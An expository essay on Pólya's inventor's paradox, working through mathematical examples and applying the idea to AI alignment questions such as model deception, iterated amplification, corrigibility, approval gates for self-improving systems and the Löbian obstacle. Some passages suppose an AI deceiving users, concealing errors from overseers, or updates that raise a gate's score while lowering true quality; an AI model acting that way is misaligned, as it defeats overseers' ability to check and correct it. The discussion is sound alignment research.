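# When Generalizing an Alignment Problem Makes It Easier Rather Than Harder

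## What it means to generalize a problem

To generalize a problem is to replace it with a wider one that includes the original as a special case. This usually makes more work, but sometimes the wider problem is easier to solve. The mathematician George Pólya called this the inventor's paradox. Mathematicians have made use of it for centuries, and more recently it has shaped research on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Several groups in that field have chosen to work on a much broader question than the one that worries them in practice.

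*How to Solve It* (Pólya, 1945) illustrates the idea with a puzzle about a regular octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces, shaped like two square pyramids glued base to base. Given the octahedron and a straight line in space, the task is to find a plane that contains the line and cuts the octahedron's volume in half. Most people start with the details of the octahedron, asking which faces the plane would cross, what shape the two pieces would have, and how to compute their volumes. This approach leads to many cases, all with unpleasant algebra.

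Now forget that the solid is an octahedron and keep one fact about it, that it has a centre of symmetry. This is a point O such that, for every point of the solid, the point equally far away on the opposite side of O also belongs to the solid. Take any plane through O. Reflecting the solid through O carries everything on one side of the plane to the other side, and reflection leaves volumes unchanged, so the two sides must be equal. The plane that contains both O and the given line therefore solves the problem for every solid with a centre of symmetry, and an octahedron is one of them. (If the line already passes through O, any plane containing it will do.)

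Cut the Knot's *Cutting an octahedron into two halves*, a page on a mathematics website, extends the problem further, to any solid, with or without a centre of symmetry. Some plane through the given line still bisects the solid, by a continuity argument. If one side of a plane through the line is marked, the volume on the marked side minus the volume on the other varies continuously as the plane turns about the line. After half a turn, the plane is back where it started with its sides exchanged, so the difference has changed sign and must have been zero at some point. This argument covers every solid but doesn't show how to locate the plane. Someone who only needs to cut an octahedron would therefore lose a construction and gain generality they don't need.

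In stating the paradox, Pólya wrote that "the more ambitious plan may have more chances of success," provided that it rests on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present" and not on mere pretension. In the octahedron problem, that vision is the centre of symmetry, without which considering all solids would only make the problem bigger.

An exercise that Pólya set elsewhere shows why the choice of generalization matters. It asks the reader to solve three particular equations in three unknowns, two of them linear and one quadratic. Generalizing to "solve any three equations in three unknowns" doesn't help, because the problem is then too broad to suggest a method. The narrower generalization "solve any system of two linear equations and one quadratic in three unknowns" does suggest one, which is to use the linear equations to express two of the unknowns in terms of the third,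 substitute these into the quadratic, and solve it.

Pólya distinguished two kinds of generalization. One kind dilutes a small idea with a large terminology. The valuable kind condenses several seemingly unrelated ideas into one concept. His example was group theory, the abstract study of symmetry, which gave a common expression to ideas previously scattered across algebra, number theory, geometry and crystallography. *two definitions of generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar contrast in programming. One can write a general function by removing the details that distinguish its inputs, or by adding "a big switch statement", a list of separate instructions for each kind of input. Both functions accept every input, but the second only moves the complexity elsewhere, and the programmer learns nothing from writing it.

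### Harder in logic, easier to find

An obvious objection to the paradox is that a special case can't be harder than the general problem, since anyone who can bisect every centrally symmetric solid can bisect an octahedron.

In the logical sense, a general problem can't be easier than its special cases. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) states formally that a general method of solving a problem for every x yields a solution for each x, while the converse fails in general. Fermat's last theorem is a familiar example. Whether xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ can be checked by arithmetic for any four particular whole numbers, but the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy the equation for any n above 2, went unproved for some 350 years.

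The general problem need not be strictly harder than the special one, however. The two can be equivalent, and then the solver can reach the original through a different special case. Pólya's favourite example was Euclid's second proof of Pythagoras' theorem, that the squares on the two short sides of a right triangle, a and b, add up to the square on the longest side, c. The proof replaces the squares with any three similar figures, one on each side. Their areas are λa², λb² and λc² for some fixed number λ that depends on the shape, so the equation for the new figures is the old equation multiplied by λ. Proving it for one shape therefore proves it for all of them, including squares.

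So we can pick the most convenient shape, which is the triangle itself. A perpendicular from the right angle to the longest side cuts it into two smaller triangles, each similar to the whole, with longest sides a and b. The areas of the two pieces add up to the area of the whole, and the theorem follows. Going from a general problem or result back to a particular case is called specializing, and here we end with a different particular case from the one we started with.

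Generalizing a problem can make its solution easier to find. In *Making a problem easier by making it harder*, the mathematician Cook recalled being stuck on a question about a differential equation in an oral examination. The examiner offered a harder question, meaning a more general one, and then an even harder one, at which point Cook saw the answer. Cook described the later questions as "logically harder but psychologically easier".

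*Arguments for the Effectiveness of Human Problem Solving* (2015) offers an explanation for why generalizing can make a problem easier. People solve problems partly by recalling similar ones, and every detail in a problem is one more thing that has to match. With fewer details, there are more matches and a smaller tree of associations to search. This argument about how minds work has no experiment behind it, but people who build theorem-proving software have encountered something similar. Gowers (2023), in *Automatic abstraction*, warned that a program would be quite limited without some capacity to abstract and generalize from an early stage. The difficulty arises when the program searches a library of known results for one that might help.

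The anecdotes probably make the technique look better than it is. Cook pointed out that the examiner already knew the answer, and that someone who generalizes a problem for you is also giving you a hint. Textbook examples have the same defect, since whoever picked them knew which property would matter. Pólya partly conceded this in the octahedron case when he called inventing the second problem the main achievement and solving it only a minor part of the work. A solver working alone has to invent that second problem, with no guarantee that it will help.

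Experience with teaching the method is also mixed. In a 1990 foreword to Pólya's book, the mathematician Ian Stewart reported that coaches of mathematical Olympiad teams found that students learned to solve problems through talent and a great deal of practice rather than by following Pólya's strategies. Early AI programmers could not get computers to use the strategies by themselves either, but they had more success after embedding them in richer systems of inference. Stewart still thought Pólya was right, provided people treat the strategies as guidelines for experienced problem solvers rather than as rules.

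### Strengthening and relaxing

People use the word "generalizing" for two moves that go wrong in opposite ways.

Strengthening means replacing the original claim with one that implies it. Moving from the octahedron to every solid with a centre of symmetry is a strengthening, because the solver must now solve the problem for all of them. So is switching to a more exact claim, which makes many proofs by induction possible. Proving the stronger claim also proves the original. But the stronger claim may be false or too hard to prove, and the solver may abandon a modest, true claim to pursue it.

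Relaxing a problem means dropping or weakening a constraint, so that more answers count as solutions. Leibniz used this approach to describe a way of finding the tangent to a curve at a given point. The first step is to find a line that crosses the curve at that point and at a second point a chosen distance away, which is routine algebra. The next is to shrink that distance to zero. The relaxed problem is easier because it allows a gap between the two points, and closing the gap turns its answer into an answer to the original problem. Without such a step, the answer to a relaxed problem may be useless.

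Both dangers occur in school algebra. Squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x gives x + 2 = x², which has the solutions 2 and −1, but only 2 satisfies the original equation. The squared equation is a weaker condition, so it admits an extra solution. Dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives x = 2, which loses the solution 0 because the new condition is stronger than the old. Pólya wrote that a narrower condition loses solutions and a wider one admits "adventitious" solutions that have nothing to do with the problem. He added that a solver who narrows and then widens the condition during a long argument may "lose track of the original problem completely".

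Strengthening a problem and relaxing it are easy to confuse because both can involve dropping a condition. Dropping a condition on what the solver is given, such as that the solid is an octahedron, strengthens the problem because the solver can assume less and must cover more cases. It relaxes the problem if the condition is instead on what the solver must produce, such as that the line locally touches the curve at only one point.

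### A question about an AI model, widened three ways

Alignment is a research problem partly because developers train modern AI models on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so nobody can read a model's aims off its code. The word "alignment" doesn't specify what the system should aim at. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of the online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, counts a system as aligned if its motivation matches what its designer intended, whether the designer wanted it to share one supervisor's values, share humanity's values, or only design a better solar cell.

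The problem can also be defined more or less broadly. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* adopts a version between two extremes. One extreme requires only that an AI perform one technically demanding task with less than an even chance of killing everyone. The other requires a solution that would keep working up to the most intelligent system that physics allows.

Consider a question that a company might ask before releasing a product: will this model deceive its users? As it stands, the question concerns one network, the conversations that network will actually have, and methods that run on existing computers. A researcher can widen it along any of these lines:

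- To all models: find a method that takes any network and determines whether it will deceive its users.
- To all inputs: show that no input, including one that an adversary built for the purpose, would lead this model to deceive.
- To unlimited computing power: describe a procedure that would answer the question if computation cost nothing.

Asking about all models or all inputs strengthens the question. A method that worked on every network would work on this one, but there may be no such method. A proof that covered every input would cover next week's conversations, but the claim might be false because of a single string that no user will ever type. Assuming unlimited computing power relaxes the question, since procedures that nobody could run then count as answers. Such a procedure might clarify what "deceive" means, but the company would still have nothing to run before the release. A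 research programme can do both at once, demanding success on every input while ignoring how much computation that takes. Pólya's warning about losing track of the original problem is then quite relevant.

### Worst case, average case and polynomial time

In theoretical computer science, a method meets a worst-case requirement if it succeeds on every admissible input, and an average-case requirement if it succeeds on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The usual standard of speed for a practical algorithm is polynomial time. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) gives the worst-case form of this standard, in which the longest running time on inputs of size n grows no faster than nᵏ, up to a constant factor, for some fixed k. If the time grows as n³, doubling the input size multiplies the time by eight. If it grows as 2ⁿ, adding a single symbol to the input doubles the time,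 so even a modest input can take too long for any computer.

Which algorithm is better can depend on what we require of it. The standard example is the simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s for linear programs, problems such as maximizing a factory's profit subject to limits on labour and materials. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) recounts that the method performs superbly in practice but takes exponential time in the worst case. An engineer who considered only the worst case would instead choose the ellipsoid method, the first algorithm for linear programs with a polynomial worst-case guarantee, even though it is too slow to compete with the simplex method on real problems.

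By the 1980s theorists had proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time on average over random inputs. But Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed analysis of algorithms*, noted that researchers did not accept this as an explanation of its performance, since practical linear programs have structure that random ones lack. They instead took the worst input, perturbed it slightly at random, and showed that the expected running time is polynomial. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) argues that this explanation also has serious limitations, and proves that a version of the method that perturbs the bounds of the linear program it is solving runs in expected polynomial time. After some fifty years, theorists still disagree about which inputs a good explanation should cover.

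The argument has little practical importance for the simplex method, because nobody designs a factory schedule to slow down the software. Some alignment researchers insist on the worst case partly because people do design prompts to make language models misbehave.

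## Proving a stronger claim in order to have more to work with

Mathematical induction gives the simplest cases in which a stronger claim is easier to prove. To prove a claim about every whole number from 1 up, we prove it for 1 and then show that if it holds for some number n, it also holds for n + 1. Mathematicians call this second part the induction step, and the assumption that the claim holds for n the induction hypothesis. If we strengthen the claim, we have to prove more about n + 1, but we can also assume more about n, and sometimes the stronger assumption helps enough to make the proof easier.

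Take the sum of the reciprocals of the squares,

Sₙ = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

and suppose we want to show that it is less than 2 for every n. The claim holds for n = 1, since S₁ = 1. For the induction step we assume that Sₙ < 2 and add the next term, 1/(n+1)². All that follows is that Sₙ₊₁ < 2 + 1/(n+1)², which is not good enough. For all the hypothesis tells us, Sₙ might be so close to 2 that the next term pushes it over.

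A smaller constant doesn't help. The sums increase toward π²/6, about 1.645, so the stronger claim "less than 1.7" is also true, but its induction step fails in the same way. We need a claim that leaves room for the remaining terms.

Try Sₙ ≤ 2 − 1/n. For n = 1, both sides equal 1. For the induction step, the hypothesis gives

Sₙ₊₁ ≤ 2 − 1/n + 1/(n+1)²,

and we want the right-hand side to be at most 2 − 1/(n+1). That amounts to showing that 1/(n+1)² ≤ 1/n − 1/(n+1). The difference on the right equals 1/(n(n+1)), and n(n+1) is smaller than (n+1)², so the inequality holds. Hence Sₙ is at most 2 − 1/n for every n, and so less than 2.

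We can find the 1/n by working backwards. If we keep a reserve r(n) below 2, the induction step requires the reserve to shrink by at least 1/(n+1)² as n goes to n + 1, to make room for the new term. The reserve 1/n shrinks by slightly more than that. An even stronger claim might be false. For example, "less than 1.6" holds for the first 21 sums and fails at the 22nd, so testing it on ten or twenty cases would not show that it is false.

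An induction hypothesis can also be too weak because it fixes a variable that should be allowed to vary. *A Novice-Friendly Induction Tactic for Lean* (Limperg, 2021) gives the example of proving that if n + n = m + m, then n = m. Suppose we fix m and use induction on n. In the induction step we know that (n+1) + (n+1) = m + m, and subtracting 2 from both sides gives n + n = (m−1) + (m−1). We want to conclude that n = m − 1, but our hypothesis is only about m. If it covers every m, we can apply it to m − 1 and finish the proof.

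Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its standard induction command produces the narrower hypothesis unless the user asks for the wider one, and beginners often can't tell why they are stuck. Limperg wrote a command that produces the most general hypothesis by default. That hypothesis is sometimes more general than necessary, but Limperg considers this better for novices than one that is too narrow, since they can always specialize it. In this example, the wider hypothesis carries no risk, because the original claim was already about every m.

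### How theorem provers generalize

An automated prover lacks a mathematician's sense of what is plausible, so it needs another way to decide when to strengthen a claim. Moore and Wirth (2013), in *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic*, recount that until 1973 people thought induction too creative to automate. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, working in Edinburgh, then built a prover that could do it, the first of a long line. These provers put a conjecture through a series of stages. Just before induction, one stage strengthens the conjecture by replacing a repeated expression with a new variable, and another strengthens it by removing conditions that look irrelevant.

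Moore and Wirth describe generalization as sound but unsafe. It is sound because it never leads the prover to accept a false theorem, and unsafe because the prover may replace a true conjecture with a false one, which they call over-generalization.

People's own conjectures rarely need the treatment, according to Moore and Wirth, because mathematicians learn to state theorems generally enough for induction. The need usually arises in the middle of a proof, when one induction leaves behind a statement that requires another. Their example uses the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. Three rules define it:

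- A(0, y) = y + 1
- A(x+1, 0) = A(x, 1)
- A(x+1, y+1) = A(x, A(x+1, y))

The task is to prove that y < A(x, y). In one case of the induction, the prover has to derive y + 1 < A(x, A(x+1, y)) from two assumptions, y < A(x+1, y) and A(x+1, y) < A(x, A(x+1, y)). It replaces A(x+1, y) with u and A(x, A(x+1, y)) with v, then discards where u and v came from. This leaves the claim that if y < u and u < v, then y + 1 < v, which is true of any whole numbers and is proved by a further induction. Moore and Wirth rank this lemma among the most useful in the theory of the natural numbers, and every Boyer–Moore prover except the first can generate it without help.

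To avoid over-generalizing, the provers follow rules of thumb. They prefer to replace an expression that occurs several times, especially on both sides of an equation or in both a condition and the conclusion. They replace a small expression before a larger one that contains it, since this gives a weaker conjecture and leaves the stronger one available for later. They never replace certain expressions, such as one whole side of an equation, because that would turn a statement about a particular quantity into the same statement about any quantity, which is almost always false.

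These rules don't always work. NQTHM, a later Boyer–Moore prover, once reached a true statement about rotating a list, which means moving items one by one from the front to the back. If we add an item z to the end of a list x and rotate by the length of x, we get z followed by x rotated by its own length. NQTHM replaced "the length of x", which appears on both sides, with an arbitrary number k. This made the statement false, because when k = 0 nothing moves, and z is at the end of the list on one side of the equation and at the front on the other. NQTHM tried several more inductions and generalizations before it detected that it was looping and stopped. Testing the new statement on a list of two items would have avoided these attempts.

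### Shorter proofs from stronger systems

A solver can also prove the claim in a stronger system of axioms and rules. General statements in first-order arithmetic are about numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds general statements about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds those about sets of such sets, and so on. Each system proves some theorems that the one below it can't. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that moving up a level can also drastically shorten the proofs of theorems that the lower system already proves.

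The logician Buss gives the exact statement in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. No computable function of the number of steps in a theorem's proof at one level bounds the number of steps in its shortest proof at the level below. Even for the Ackermann function, some theorem's shortest lower-level proof has more steps than the function allows.

Gödel never published a proof. Other logicians later proved versions that measured length in symbols, or that counted steps but restricted the language. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof that counts steps in arithmetic with ordinary addition and multiplication. It establishes the even stronger result that there is an infinite family of theorems that the higher system proves within some fixed number of steps, while no fixed number is enough for the lower system.

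A self-referential sentence shows how a stronger assumption can shorten a proof. The sentence states that it has no proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order system for whole numbers, shorter than a googolplex symbols, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and checking the proof within Peano arithmetic would also disprove the sentence there, making the system inconsistent. So anyone who assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove the sentence in a few lines. This short proof isn't available within Peano arithmetic, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Peano arithmetic can still prove the sentence through a check that no string shorter than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but that takes more than a googolplex symbols.

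George Boolos gave an example without self-reference in "A Curious Inference" (1987). Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, set out its five premises, which we can read as being about the whole numbers from 1 up:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y+1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x+1, y+1) = f(x, f(x+1, y))
- 1 has the property D.
- If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. The obvious proof is to apply the last premise again and again, starting from 1, but f(5, 5) is too large for this proof to be written out. The premises make f(2, y) equal to 2 to the power y, and f(3, y) equal to a tower of y twos, each the exponent of the one below. Even f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Boolos proved that in one standard textbook system of first-order logic, any derivation of the conclusion must contain at least f(4, 4) symbols. In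 second-order logic, however, Ketland (2022) estimates that a derivation takes about a page or two, in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, which gives a version of the proof for another proof assistant.

A property is inductive if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does, and a number is reachable if it has every inductive property. The short proof establishes a stronger claim, that f(x, y) is reachable whenever y is. For x = 1 this is easy, since f(1, y) starts at 2 and increases by 2 each time y increases by 1. Suppose the claim holds for x. Then f(x+1, 1) is 2, which is reachable. And if f(x+1, y) is reachable, so is f(x+1, y+1), because it equals f(x, f(x+1, y)) and the claim holds for x. So "f(x+1, y) is reachable" is an inductive property of y, and every reachable y has it. Four such steps take us from x = 1 to x = 5. Since 5 is reachable, so is f(5, 5), and it therefore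 has every inductive property, including D.

First-order logic can't express "reachable", because the definition quantifies over all properties. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that letting the first-order prover use intermediate lemmas doesn't help, because the lemma it would need can't be stated in first-order logic.

Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to several automated provers for higher-order logic. None could solve it unaided. Given two definitions, one of an inductive property and one saying that f(x, y) is reachable, the provers found the lemmas and completed the proof. A single definition combining the two was also enough, and the prover E used it to finish in a few milliseconds. Almost all the difficulty was in choosing the concept. Pólya similarly thought that the main achievement in the octahedron puzzle was inventing the second problem.

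### AI systems that train or approve their successors

Computer scientists call a property an invariant if it holds at the start of a process and each step preserves it. Some proposals for aligning AI depend on finding one, because they use a chain of systems, each of which trains, builds or approves the next.

Iterated amplification, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for tasks too difficult for people to judge directly, is such a chain. It starts with a weak model that has learned to answer easy questions as a person would. In the amplification step, a person answers a harder question by splitting it into parts, giving the parts to copies of the model and combining the answers. The person and the copies together can do more than either could alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to produce these combined answers directly. The new model replaces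 the old one, and the cycle repeats. If each round adds some ability, the last model may be far more capable than the person who started the process.

The argument for safety is by induction. The first model has to be safe, a person working with safe assistants has to form a safe team, and a model trained on a safe team's answers has to be safe. Whether these steps hold depends on how we define "safe".

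If it means that the model answers well on the questions we have tested, the argument fails in the same way as it did with "less than 2". The next round involves new questions, which the hypothesis doesn't cover, and a team that consults its assistants a thousand times can go wrong because of one bad answer. To hold from one round to the next, the property must also cover questions unlike those in training. It must also cover what the model is trying to do, since an assistant that conceals its errors will spoil the training of its successor.

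Christiano's main candidate was corrigibility, a disposition to help overseers notice and correct the system's mistakes. It is appealing because a slightly flawed but corrigible model might help its overseers fix the flaw before they train the next one. But the induction assumes that distillation preserves corrigibility, and the argument doesn't show that it does. Christiano later looked for such gaps systematically by trying to tell a plausible story in which a proposal fails.

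Preserving a property almost every time isn't enough for a long chain. If each round has a 99% chance of keeping the model safe, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 100 rounds is about 37%. But if the chance of failure in round k is at most 1/k² of a percent, the total stays below 2% however many rounds there are, because the sum of 1/k² is always less than 2. This standard is demanding because the limit on the chance of failure is ten thousand times smaller in round 100 than in round 1, even though the later models are more capable and probably harder to check.

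Developers could instead test every new system before accepting it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, model the test as a gate, a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. The gate can perfectly compare scores that it can compute in a limited time. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score the gate computes and lowers the true one, so the gate preserves the wrong property at each step.

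We also cannot build a gate that accepts exactly the updates that improve the true score. For any proposed gate, Moser and colleagues describe a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible. These proofs cover gates that must give a correct verdict on every possible program, so they don't rule out a gate that can reject good updates. For example, a gate that rejects everything never approves a bad update. The practical question is how much progress a cautious gate would let through.

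### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a chain of agents, each of which takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action meets its goal. Can such an agent prove that building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule would meet its goal?

If the successor had already found a proof that an action was acceptable, the first agent could check the proof and agree. But the first agent has to decide whether to delegate before any such proof exists. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that this makes delegation harder than approving a single action, because the first agent must affirm every judgement the successor might make. The natural way to do so is to prove the general statement that whatever T proves is true. Everything done by the successor, and by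 its own successor, would then be acceptable.

Löb's theorem rules this out. Let T be a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and let P be any sentence. The theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. So if T could prove this conditional for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T does not prove P. Then adding "P is false" to T gives a consistent system, T′. Suppose also that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Since T′ includes T and assumes P is false, it can prove that T does not prove P, and therefore that adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. T′ would then prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do. So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only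 if it already proves P, in which case the agent does not need to trust anyone about P.

Strengthening T avoids this problem for a limited number of generations. If the first agent uses T plus an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. More axioms of this kind allow a longer chain, but each generation must give one up until none are left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an infinite chain in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

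Another response is to change the logic of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three conditions: the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple inference, it believes that it has those beliefs, and it believes every theorem of its logic.

These, together with sentences that refer to the agent's own beliefs, are enough to derive Löb's theorem. As a result, many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent, including ones that underlie models of agents in game theory and computer science. The paper offers two alternatives that avoid this inconsistency and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. With this approach, the agent has to do without some principle that looked harmless.

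A third response replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, later achieved a form of self-trust. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) apply Armstrong's observation to agents that maximize expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

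Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. The theorem assumes that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes only one decision has no later decision to trust.

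Their second theorem lets the agent choose one action at a time, but it needs a further assumption, roughly that if some overall policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions will also look at least as good. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Using probability avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, but they still have to explain why the agent should trust itself. They go on to look for weaker assumptions, and describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

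Some researchers doubt that the obstacle matters for real AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI had already moved from logic to statistical learning. An agent's proofs about the world also depend on assumed probabilities, including how reliable its memory is, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The best argument for proofs is that errors accumulate over many self-modifications. An agent that modified itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error each time, should expect about a thousand serious errors. Proofs could reduce errors from faulty reasoning, but not errors from a false assumption about the world, which every later version of the agent might inherit.

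Researchers may also be able to avoid needing such general trust. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, thought the obstacle was important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but preferred to work on a narrower problem. The commenter would assume that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed, while the AI it produces can still become very powerful. Researchers would then have to establish only once that the fixed part is sound, and the AI would never have to approve a replacement for it.

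## Moving a problem into a larger space where new tools apply

Generalizing can give the solver a new tool, as well as more to assume in an induction proof. The solver places the problem in a larger family, applies a method that works only on the family, and then returns to the original case. Lawrence Evans, whose lecture notes on control theory Cook quotes, calls this an example of mathematical wisdom and illustrates it with the integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity.

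This integral is the area between the horizontal axis and a wave that shrinks as x grows, with area below the axis counted as negative. The usual method is to find a function whose derivative is sin(x)/x, but because of the x in the denominator, no combination of the standard functions has that derivative.

Conrad, in *Differentiating Under the Integral Sign*, gets rid of it by multiplying the integrand by e^(−tx), where t is a new parameter. With every integral running from 0 to infinity, this defines

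F(t) = ∫ e^(−tx) · sin(x)/x dx,

and the original problem is to find F(0). A single number gives us nothing to differentiate, but F is a function of t. Differentiating e^(−tx) with respect to t gives −x·e^(−tx), and this x cancels the one in the denominator:

F′(t) = −∫ e^(−tx) · sin(x) dx = −1/(1 + t²).

The integral in the middle is a textbook exercise. Since −1/(1 + t²) is the derivative of −arctan t, F(t) = C − arctan t for some constant C. As t grows, F(t) tends to 0, because it is at most 1/t in size, and arctan t tends to π/2. Hence C = π/2, and F(t) = π/2 − arctan t for every positive t. Setting t = 0 gives π/2 for the original integral.

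The physicist Richard Feynman learned this trick from a textbook in high school and said it earned him his reputation for doing integrals. Colleagues brought him integrals they couldn't solve with their own tools, and he had a different tool to try.

The last step needs care because the calculation assumed that t was positive. At t = 0 the areas above and below the axis are both infinite, and the total is finite only because successive waves nearly cancel. Conrad gives two proofs that the step is valid, one of which shows that F(t) differs from the original integral by at most 3t. Where we put the parameter also matters. If we put it inside the sine, as in ∫ sin(tx)/x dx, the integral equals π/2 for every positive t, so varying t doesn't help. Differentiating under the integral sign then gives ∫ cos(tx) dx = 0, but the integral on the left doesn't converge.

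### From intervals to functions

The multiples of √2 have fractional parts (the part after the decimal point) of 0.414, 0.828, 0.243, 0.657, 0.071 and so on. Hermann Weyl's equidistribution theorem implies that these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. More precisely, for any irrational number α and any interval between 0 and 1, the share of the first N multiples of α whose fractional parts land in the interval approaches the interval's length as N grows.

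Counting the points in the interval directly is awkward, so we restate the count as an average. Let f be the function that equals 1 inside the interval and 0 outside it. The share of points in the interval is the average of f over the points, and the length of the interval is the integral of f. So the theorem is that the average approaches the integral. We can now extend this claim to every continuous function that takes equal values at 0 and 1.

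The larger family contains the waves e^(2πimx), where m is a whole number, which are far easier to average than the original functions. Harvard University's lecture notes *Introduction to exponential sums; Weyl equidistribution* give Weyl's 1914 theorem that intervals, continuous functions and waves are equivalent tests, so a sequence that passes one passes them all, even though the larger family seems to demand much more. The tests are equivalent because sums of waves can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, and continuous functions can closely enclose the interval's function from above and below.

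It remains to check the waves. For m = 0 the wave is always 1 and there is nothing to prove. Every other wave has integral 0, so its average must tend to 0. Write r for e^(2πimα). At the successive multiples of α, the wave takes the values r, r², r³ and so on, and these form a geometric series with the sum

(r^(N+1) − r)/(r − 1).

Every power of r is a complex number of size 1, so the numerator is at most 2 in size. The denominator isn't zero, because r could equal 1 only if mα were a whole number, and α is irrational. The sum therefore stays below a fixed bound however many terms it has, so its average over N terms tends to 0 as N grows. For √2 and m = 1, the sum never exceeds 1.04 in size.

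This argument, like Euclid's proof of Pythagoras' theorem, generalizes a problem and then specializes to a different case from the one it started with. Returning to intervals loses nothing, because the tests are equivalent. Weyl mainly applied the test to sequences such as n²√2, but it also gives the distribution of the leading digits of n!, the product of the first n whole numbers.

### Letting a learner answer in a different form

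In computer science, a solver can enlarge the set of permitted answers. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A hidden rule labels objects, each described by n yes-or-no features, as positive or negative. The learner is given the form of the rule and labelled objects drawn at random from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new objects from the same distribution. It must do so in polynomial time, for every hidden rule of that form and every distribution.

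Suppose the hidden rule is a three-term DNF formula. Such a formula has three lists of conditions, called terms. Each condition is a literal, meaning a feature or its negation, and an object is positive if it meets every condition on at least one list. In 1988, Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules if it must answer with a three-term DNF formula, unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Few computer scientists believe randomized algorithms can do this.

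The proof encodes a colouring puzzle in the examples. The puzzle is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour, and no known polynomial-time algorithm solves it in general. Each point gets its own feature and a positive example that lacks only that feature. Each link gets a negative example that lacks only the features of its two points.

A valid colouring gives a three-term formula that fits these examples. The term for red requires the features of all the points that aren't red, and the other two terms work the same way. A red point's positive example satisfies the red term. A negative example could satisfy that term only if both linked points were red, which the colouring forbids. Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples yields a valid colouring, so an algorithm that could find such a formula could solve the puzzle.

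The difficulty disappears if the learner may answer with a three-literal CNF formula. This is a list of clauses, all of which must be true, where each clause is an "or" of at most three literals. To convert a three-term DNF formula into this form, we pick one literal from each term in every possible way:

(a and b) or (c and d) or e
= (a or c or e) and (a or d or e) and (b or c or e) and (b or d or e).

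The two formulas always have the same truth value. If one of the terms is true, every clause is true because it contains a literal from that term. If all three terms are false, each contains a false literal, and the clause made of those three literals is false.

With n features there are at most (2n)³ possible clauses, so the learner can replace an intractable search with elimination. It starts with a list of all the clauses and crosses off every one that some positive example makes false. It never crosses off a clause of the hidden rule, and after enough examples the remaining list is probably accurate.

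The learner needs more examples in the larger space. Servedio gives a general bound showing that (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough, where H is the number of formulas the learner could answer with. For 100 features, with ε and δ both at 5%, that comes to about 6,700 examples for three-term DNF formulas and 111 million for lists of clauses. But the smaller number is little use, because a learner that must answer with a three-term DNF formula has no feasible way to find one that fits.

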